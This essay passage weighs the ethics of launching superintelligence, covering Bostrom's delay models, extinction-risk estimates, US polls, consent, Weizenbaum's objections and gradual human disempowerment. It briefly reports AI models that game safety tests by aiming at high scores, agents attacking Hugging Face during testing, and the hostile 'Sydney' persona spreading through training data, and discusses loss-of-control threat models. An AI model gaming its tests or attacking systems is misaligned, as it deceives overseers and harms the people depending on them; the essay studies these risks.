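Discounting barely changes the timing example. Adding the discount rate to *m*₀ + *r* lowers the launch risk to 8.7% and lengthens the delay to 3.7 years. The effect is larger when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from 8.1 months to 2.6 years.

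The effect on the choice between now and never is much larger, because most of those 1,400 years are far in the future. The 97% limit drops to 44%, and in the version with a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, the limit drops from 79% to 19%. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that in some of Bostrom's cases it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk of disaster. In the basic model, that happens only if safety work makes no progress. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

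Discounting can also favour speed if life after the launch would be better as well as longer. When Bostrom counts a year after the launch as worth two years now, an impatient person wants the better life sooner, and the delay in the example shrinks from 3.7 years to 1.5. But however good the later life might be, it would still be best to wait until the risk fell just below 20%, because waiting would improve the chance of living to enjoy it.

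Bostrom also takes into account that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This makes the best delays somewhat longer, though rarely by decades.

### Deaths that come too early

A more serious problem is that people in the model die too early. A constant 1-in-40 annual chance of death gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but it means that 2.5% of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 205 million, would die in the first year. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76%. The real number is lower because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

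This matters because the only lives lost to a short delay are those of people who die during it. Using 0.76% instead of 2.5% for the waiting period lengthens the best delay in the example from 3.2 years to about 8.5, by which time the risk is 3%. The true best delay would be slightly shorter, since people age while they wait. Still, the case for waiting is a good deal stronger than Bostrom's figures suggest, even without counting people who aren't yet born.

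The best launch date also differs from person to person. For someone with about ten years left, the formula puts the highest acceptable risk at 31%, so launching today at a 20% risk is worthwhile. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the 1-in-1,400 death rate that success would bring. She would lose almost nothing by waiting for years, so she should want the risk to fall close to zero first.

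Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He answers the objection that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life by saying that old age seems expendable mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

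### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety work probably won't progress at a steady rate, so Bostrom also builds a model in which it speeds up once the machine exists. Researchers could then study the real system and use its abilities to help them, though progress would slow once they had made the easy improvements. In many versions of this model, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the machine quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

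This plan relies on people getting accurate evidence about safety from the machine they have built. In the version with safety tests, Bostrom assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. But the experiments with reward-seeking models suggest that a machine that aims at high scores could pass every test. The tests would then make people more confident in a machine they should trust less. The plan also assumes that nothing goes wrong before deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing.

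### People who do not exist yet

Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. A cut of one full percentage point therefore saves about 82 million, roughly the number of people who now die in 16 months. If every existing life counts the same, people should accept a delay of up to 16 months to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

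On the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who might exist later, cutting extinction risk by the same percentage point is worth vastly more. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to achieve it. Civilisation could last for billions of years if it spread through space. A delay of 10 million years uses up 1% of a billion years, while a 1% risk of extinction reduces the expected future by 1%. Häggström quotes a stronger claim from the 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, that a cut of one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least 10^16 future lives.

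The gap between 16 months and 10 million years doesn't depend on any facts about AI, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree this much about delay.

Yet the impersonal view doesn't favour waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. If other dangers cause extinction at a rate *λ* each year, and the risk from launching AI falls at a rate *r* each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to *λ*/(*λ* + *r*). In his example, *λ* is 0.1% and *r* is 10%, so the risk at launch should be about 1%.

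According to Binder, a government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would accept a launch risk of nearly 9%, far more than is best for humanity. A new safety technique could therefore increase the danger if it made the machine just safe enough for such a government to launch.

People could also give future generations some weight without putting them first. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 6%. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

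Life expectancy changes little around the best date, so giving up a small amount of it can greatly reduce the risk of extinction. In the main example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. Waiting 10 years instead of 3.2 lowers life expectancy from 1,169 years to 1,076 but cuts the risk from 9.8% to 2.1%. The table applies each rule to this example.

| What people care about | Best delay | Risk at launch |
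|---|---|---|
| Their own life expectancy (Bostrom) | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 8.7% |
| The same as the first row, with today's real death rate | 8.5 years | 3.0% |
| Their own life expectancy, less 10% for future people | 11 years | 1.7% |
| Only humanity's survival (Binder, *λ* = 0.1%) | 17 years | 0.4% |

All of these delays are temporary, but they depend on safety work that keeps removing a fifth of the risk every year, and nobody knows whether it would.

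### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of human extinction against higher income. He considers how long people should use AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use.

Each further year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance that they lose everything they value about being alive. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth 6 times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they value their lives more and benefit less from additional consumption.

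How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (a risk aversion of 1 on the standard measure), the ratio is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of its starting level. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction over that time. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2), the ratio is 7*c* − 1. It then reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4.4% risk.

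Economists use both values, so the model can't settle whether a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable. It does show that greater wealth alone is a poor reason for people who are already comfortable to take large risks. Longer life is a better reason. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years don't lose their value as fast as extra goods.

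### Replies to Bostrom

Most of the argument on LessWrong was about leaving out future people. One critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others he kills. The critic added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the view all things considered. He would give it some votes in a "moral parliament" of competing ethical theories, and he thinks it is useful to work out the implications of one theory at a time. He also said that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

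The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Most politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all the people now alive led happy lives. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the enormous numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. Another commenter doubted that the public cares so much, citing a survey in which people asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad.

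Existing people also want things that a sum of life-years leaves out. The commenter Jan Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to be happy and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because concern for children favours delay and concern for ageing parents favours speed. He conceded that the wish for the world to go on would need a separate analysis, which he had put off. Häggström guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He offers no survey, though he is surely right that few people would accept a risk near 97%. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

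Another critic pointed out that Bostrom's models treat a 32% chance that everyone dies as equal to killing 32% of people, chosen by lottery, so that the rest can live for centuries. Almost anyone would call the lottery monstrous, but it at least leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom replied that his 97% figure was never meant to show what is acceptable, only the level of risk up to which life expectancy rises. He added that people may object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and that killing people by lottery differs from letting technology advance. Those points help to explain why the lottery seems so bad, but they don't make the gamble with everyone's life any better.

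In the main example, a year of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 16% and the remaining delay from 3.2 years to 2.2. The same critic was therefore wrong to worry that the recommended delay in the models would stay the same every year, so that nobody would ever launch.

Others asked why a long life should require superintelligence, when ordinary medicine or narrower AI might also slow ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it best to delay superintelligence longer, and one of his models shows this. But he never estimates how likely such progress is, and he leaves it out of his main tables.

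Kulveit expects people to quote Bostrom's comparison with surgery as an argument for moving fast, then fall back on narrower claims when anyone objects. Häggström complains that Bostrom can do something similar by saying that his calculations are not his recommendations. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. When Kulveit predicted that readers would ignore this, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible.

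### How likely is catastrophe?

All these models need a starting probability, and there is no agreed way to find one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he was giving his own view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

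*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though he gave no number. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), regard disaster as almost certain if companies build superintelligence with current methods.

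Surveys reach more people but are older. TIME cites one by the research group AI Impacts, in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. When AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

People with strong records in forecasting have been far less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. But the superforecasters also gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one. Their skill at ordinary questions may not extend to estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

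Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. An expert's number is closer to a statement of worry than to an actuary's estimate, but most listeners will assume it comes from data.

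The estimates aren't independent either. Hinton gave his 10% just after the interviewer had put Hubinger's figure to him, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two separate calculations would be. People who fear AI are also more likely to choose jobs in AI safety, so a high average among safety researchers partly reflects who enters the field.

These numbers also don't measure the risk in Bostrom's model, which is the chance of disaster if someone launches superintelligence today. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, including the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. If there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and nothing weaker could kill everyone, then a 10% overall risk means a 20% risk from the launch itself. The surveys' "extremely bad outcome" also differs from extinction, since people could permanently lose control of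 AI without dying out.

The model's best delay is also very sensitive to the initial risk. If risk falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is five weeks for an initial risk of 10%, 3.2 years for 20%, and 7.3 years for 50%. Nobody can judge the risk of an unprecedented event precisely enough to tell 10% from 20%, so such a model can't reliably give an exact launch date.

Even without giving a number, a company that keeps building is acting as if the risk were low enough. Rough estimates can still support conclusions that hold across a wide range of risks. Even a 0.38% risk to 8.2 billion people means 31 million expected deaths, so the sceptical superforecasters and Hinton alike have reason to want far more safety research. Deciding whether to wait is harder. With today's real death rate, the main example favours launching at once if the risk is below 3% and waiting if it is above. People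 who have thought about the question for years give estimates both above and below that threshold.

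## Who may take this risk on everyone's behalf?

Even if everyone agreed that launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy, that alone wouldn't entitle a company to launch it. In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. With superintelligence, a few companies are choosing to go ahead on behalf of 8.2 billion people.

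In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would say no, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the people whose lives his company's models may put at risk. Häggström accepts that AI could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes, but a larger benefit doesn't remove the need to ask people before risking their lives.

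### Why good odds are not enough

People usually defend expected value by saying that it works out in the long run. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) gives the example of a region where the expected number of road deaths is 400 a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. Luck averages out over so many accidents, so the compulsory rule will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. There is no such averaging with a single launch that might kill everyone, and Hansson says the same about nuclear war.

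An expected value also leaves out who bears the risk. In another of Hansson's examples, a chemical factory has a serious gas leak. The only qualified repairman could fix it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Venting the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes and 10 if the gas is vented, yet Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. An AI launch would put everyone in the same danger rather than single someone out, so the unfairness would lie in who decides and who gets the benefits.

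Hansson starts from a right not to have other people expose you to risk. This right can't be absolute, because then you could stop your neighbour from driving and he could stop you from heating your house with coal. The right also can't simply lapse below some probability. Robert Nozick pointed out that a theory that forbids stealing even a penny has no principled way to set such a threshold.

Hansson proposes that a person should have to bear a risk only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test. Most people endangered by cars also drive, or at least eat food that came by road. A crash kills few people, and the survivors can compensate the families and change the law. The companies building superintelligence aren't exchanging risks with anyone in this way, and the worst outcome would leave nobody to compensate. Launching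 superintelligence could still pass the test if the risk were small and everyone had a secure claim to the resulting cures, but nothing yet guarantees such a claim.

Drivers also share one set of speed limits, while AI companies mostly set their own limits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept to get advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. At 2% per release, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35).

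A small group has taken a risk of this kind once before. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead, though three of them still called further work "highly desirable" in a 1946 report. They were right, but the people who would have died if they had been wrong had no say in the decision.

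### Could anyone reasonably refuse?

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a different test, known as contractualism. An act is wrong if every principle that allowed it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains that each person may object only to what the principle does to her, so a million small complaints don't add up to a large one. But she can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

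The strength of a complaint about a mere risk is hard to judge. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, scores full health at 10 and life with a paralysed leg at 8. The second vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, compared with 8 for the first, so beforehand it is in every child's interest. But it would kill about 1,000 children, and judged afterwards, their complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg.

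Frick judges a choice by people's prospects beforehand (the "ex ante" view) and chooses the second vaccine, as most people probably would. On Rüger's numbers, he would have to keep choosing it until the risk of death reached 20%. Bostrom's calculation has the same form, but he averages over everyone, while Frick requires the gamble to be good for each person.

Frick also assumes that the children's fates are independent, which isn't true of an AI launch. Suppose instead that the second vaccine has a 0.1% chance of failing for all the children at once. Each child's prospects and the expected number of deaths stay the same, but now there is a 0.1% chance that no child survives. If that seems worse, the reason can't be any one child's complaint, so the ex ante test misses it.

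Rüger objects that the ex ante view can reward ignorance. Suppose doctors learn which 1,000 children a vaccine won't work for, then lose the list of names. They would have had to choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg if they still had the list, but now they may use the one that dooms 1,000 children, because it is again a good bet for each child. Frick would excuse the doctors' ignorance only if learning the names would cost more than they could fairly be expected to spend. An AI company that skips affordable safety research would therefore have no excuse, even if the launch looked like a good bet for everyone.

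### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. People who die of cancer during a delay didn't consent to it either.

Contractualism supports this reply more than one might expect. In the last section's main example, waiting 3.2 years cuts the risk from 20% to 9.8%. The wait adds about 140 years to a healthy 20-year-old's life expectancy but takes about 1,070 years from that of someone with about a year left. The dying therefore have the strongest complaint, and it is against waiting. This result depends on the 1,400-year lifespan and on treating the loss of a chance at extra centuries as equally bad as being killed.

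Many people think failing to save someone isn't as bad as killing them. Medical research follows this rule. Suikkanen describes a policy of choosing a tiny minority at random for dangerous experiments against their will. Before anyone knows who will be chosen, the policy could improve everyone's prospects through the knowledge gained. Yet almost everyone would reject it, even though more patients would then die of disease. Launching superintelligence for its cures, without asking anyone, looks a lot like such an experiment, except that everyone would be a subject and there would be no control group. A strict utilitarian would answer that a death is equally bad whether we cause it or fail to prevent it.

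However, a government that bans a company from developing a cure does more than let people die, because it interferes with a rescue. Sometimes that is justified. The police may stop an ambulance from racing through a crowd, even if the patient might die, because her need for treatment doesn't entitle the driver to run people over. With AI, the people put at risk are mortal too and could benefit from a cure, so some of them would gladly take the risk. That is a good reason to ask them, but it doesn't give AI developers the right to choose for them.

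Letting people die of disease differs morally from exposing them to a new danger, but the difference isn't large enough to justify ignoring 62 million deaths a year. It mainly affects who has the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) concludes that supporters of AGI must show that the risks are manageable, and that opponents don't have to show that they aren't. The law supports both sides to some extent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life gives governments a duty to regulate AI, but also cites a UNESCO recommendation that governments use AI to protect that right.

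### What Americans say they want

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against unsafe AI. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or ever. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30% chose "never". For "expert-level" AI, which is close to human-level, 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted a halt until developers could prove it safe. Only 5% wanted either technology "as quickly as possible".

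The institute released the poll alongside its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people who were unsure. In Bryson Gillette's breakdown, 16% supported developing superhuman AI as fast as possible or through normal business processes.

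Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also rated reasons for and against building it, including human extinction. The description mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but it raised extinction with people who may rarely think about it. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both.

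The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, deliberately varied the wording in its survey for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On June 10 and 11, 2026, it asked 1,007 likely US voters about a temporary ban that would stop companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| What voters had to judge | For the ban or halt | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
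| A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| "Don't build AI smarter than humans until companies can show control" (agree or disagree; wording shortened) | 82% | 8% |

The ban and the halt in the last row are similar policies, but support ranges from 21% to 82%. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, and the last question offered no alternative. The first two rows suggest that many voters choose a ban only when the alternative is no rules at all. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated another pollster's question about AI in 2023, it found slightly less support and suggested that its more neutral framing might be the reason.

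Pollsters with no campaign to promote also find that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

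However, the headline on CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness that might have preferred a different result, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% wanted speed even if it meant sacrificing those rules. Far fewer people expect certain doom. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran in late May and early June, 22% agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

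In polls with different sponsors and wordings, few Americans want AI companies to go faster, and large majorities want control to come first. Support for a ban depends heavily on the other options offered.

### Would a majority count as consent?

In medicine, each patient decides whether to consent, and a majority of patients on a ward can't consent to surgery for the rest. Häggström doubts that this standard can work for projects that affect everyone, because giving each person a veto would block every such project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In reply to Bostrom, he says that builders should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

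Majorities already impose some risks on minorities, for example by licensing nuclear power stations. People who lose such a vote can usually move away, sue for damages or try to win the next election. If the launch of such machines went wrong, they could do none of these things, so a narrow majority doesn't seem enough. Children also couldn't vote. A poll gives even less justification, since people answer in seconds and nothing depends on what they say. But the polls are evidence against any company's claim to have the public's tacit consent.

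A majority vote to wait overrules patients who would rather take the risk, just as a vote to launch overrules people who would rather not. If exposing people to a new danger needs more justification than leaving them with an existing one, a vote to wait can be legitimate with less support than a vote to launch. Someone who rejects that distinction would have to require the same majority for both.

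All these polls are American, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and extinction would affect everyone equally. The benefits probably wouldn't be equal. A farmer in Malawi may have more to gain from new medicine than an engineer in San Francisco, because more of the people around him die young. But many of them die of diseases that doctors elsewhere can already cure, so he has reason to ask for more than a promise of new medicine before he agrees to the risk.

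## What objections remain if control holds?

Asking for people's consent matters most when the machines might kill them. But even if researchers remove that danger and every machine reliably obeys its owner, people could still hand over decisions they ought to make themselves, or lose the influence that comes from being needed. And if machines can suffer, obedient ones would have no way to escape their suffering.

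### Decisions people should make themselves

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. People confided in it, which disturbed him. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that some tasks should never be given to computers, however well they perform them.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took Weizenbaum's book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that a computer would learn from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters.

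Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could test this prediction, but he offered no evidence for it.

Another part of Weizenbaum's case is harder to test. According to SSRC's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which is a form of calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. The nurse with the doubtful alarm did both. She chose to count a missed emergency as 100 times worse than a needless call, and the rest was arithmetic. A machine could infer that number from what nurses usually do, but it would then be copying their choices, including any they would be ashamed to defend.

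Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, tried to restate Weizenbaum's argument more calmly. Kuipers, who worked at MIT's AI laboratory, expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. Judges and psychiatrists need to share much of the culture of the people they deal with, so he thought computers were unsuitable for those jobs for technical rather than moral reasons. If he is right, the objection disappears once machines understand people well enough.

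Accuracy seems to be only part of what people want from a decision about them. A prisoner applying for parole wants an accurate prediction of whether he will reoffend, but he also wants a hearing from someone who can answer for the decision, which a more accurate machine doesn't give him. Kuipers accepted something close to this point, since he insisted that a human is responsible for anything a machine does until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

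Relying on human judgment also has drawbacks, because judges can be tired or prejudiced and many people who need a therapist can't get one. A rule against machine therapy would protect an ideal of humanity but leave some of those people without help. These drawbacks are a good reason not to exclude machines from whole professions, but a weaker reason to let them send people to prison or to deny a patient a human doctor when she asks for one. Weizenbaum's objection therefore supports a fairly narrow limit on use, because it has little force against a machine that reads X-rays.

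Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to give up two kinds of research entirely. Downes, who writes about education and technology, describes them as work that would disgust any civilised person and work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. One of Weizenbaum's examples of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping. But the same technology provides captions for deaf people, and a ban on the second kind would rule out almost every important invention. Weizenbaum admitted that these judgments had no moral force for anyone but himself.

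### Institutions that no longer need people

People can usually take back a single decision they have given to a machine. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when people give up nearly all their decisions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work and thought to run. Nobody has seen how these institutions behave without that work and thought.

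In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff, or has people check every decision, will lose business to one that doesn't. People will also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which will make them easier to replace. As wages shrink, ordinary people will control a smaller share of spending.

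People could lose influence even as they get richer. Suppose the economy grows thirtyfold, but people's share of all spending falls from 100% to 5%, with AI-run companies spending the rest. People can then spend 50% more (0.05 × 30 = 1.5). But if the price of land rises in step with the economy, they can afford only a twentieth as much land (1.5 / 30 = 0.05). Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence amid prosperity "relative disempowerment". They call it "absolute" when people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

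Culture has similarly depended on people. An idea needed human followers to spread, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Now AI systems can write and pass on stories and arguments, and an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, and companies now train their products to avoid such behaviour.

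Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and the spread of voting rights partly to this need. If most revenue comes from AI companies and machines do the policing, governments have less reason to listen to citizens. Better control of machines would make this problem worse, because a perfectly obedient machine would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as police officers sometimes do. Elections might continue, with AI systems drafting laws and advising politicians, while voters lost the ability to change much.

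A healthy institution may not be able to rescue a failing one. The state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, for example, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state's goodwill just as the state stopped depending on them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to oil states, which depend on oil revenue rather than on their citizens' work. It recommends taxing AI early, before governments lose their reasons to look after people. But the tax would make governments depend on revenue from AI, so it would do more about citizens' poverty than about their political weakness. The paper also goes too far in including Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.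 Many Saudis are well off but have little say in how they are governed, so the country better illustrates relative disempowerment. Norway also has a great deal of oil money but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. If that is the reason, countries should strengthen their institutions before machines replace most workers.

Another objection to the gradual argument is that if machines always obey, somebody still gives the orders, so the result looks like rule by a few owners or officials. That would be terrible for everyone else, but people have long experience of resisting it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners are under pressure too, because one who insists on understanding every decision will fall behind a rival who lets the machines decide. Each machine could follow its instructions exactly, and the overall result could still be something nobody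 wanted. This reply is convincing for companies in a fast-moving market, but less so for a government or company far enough ahead to slow down.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in such scenarios makes things worse. The societies in them slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected technologies. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the machines arrive. The polls in which about two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too quickly give him some support. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that pressure from other parts of society would wear it down. Neither side estimates how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would end well, since a major social conflict over AI could itself do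 great damage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. A country that lets AI run its tax office can still take back control if it has enough trained people to run the office and its citizens can vote out the government.

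The argument therefore mainly supports limits on use. People should keep the jobs in which the ability to refuse matters, such as soldier and judge, even where machines would be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, so that people notice the drift in time. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. If competition broke down every limit, the argument would support a ban on building machines that can replace people in most jobs, since no other option would remain.

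### Machines that replace and machines that assist

For now, most people compete with other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that direct competition with AI agents will come later. So it matters whether engineers try to build machines that help workers or machines that imitate them.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson argues that AI developers too often aim to imitate people. He named the trap after Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a worker did, from augmentation, in which it lets a worker do something new. Both can raise productivity, but automation weakens the worker's bargaining power, while augmentation strengthens it.

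Suppose a nurse's work is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital that can't replace her, and she could earn $40,000 elsewhere. Any wage between those figures benefits both sides, and if they split the difference, she earns $70,000. If a machine could do her job for $50,000, the hospital wouldn't pay her more than that, so splitting the difference would give her $45,000, even if the hospital never bought the machine. A tool that raised the value of her work to $130,000 but was useless without her would raise her wage to $85,000.

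Brynjolfsson adds that much valuable knowledge has been in people's heads, where nobody else can own it. Once a machine has the knowledge, its owner can copy and sell it. Workers then depend on the owners' generosity, or on a government in which they have lost influence. In what he calls the Turing Trap, people without power have no way to improve their position.

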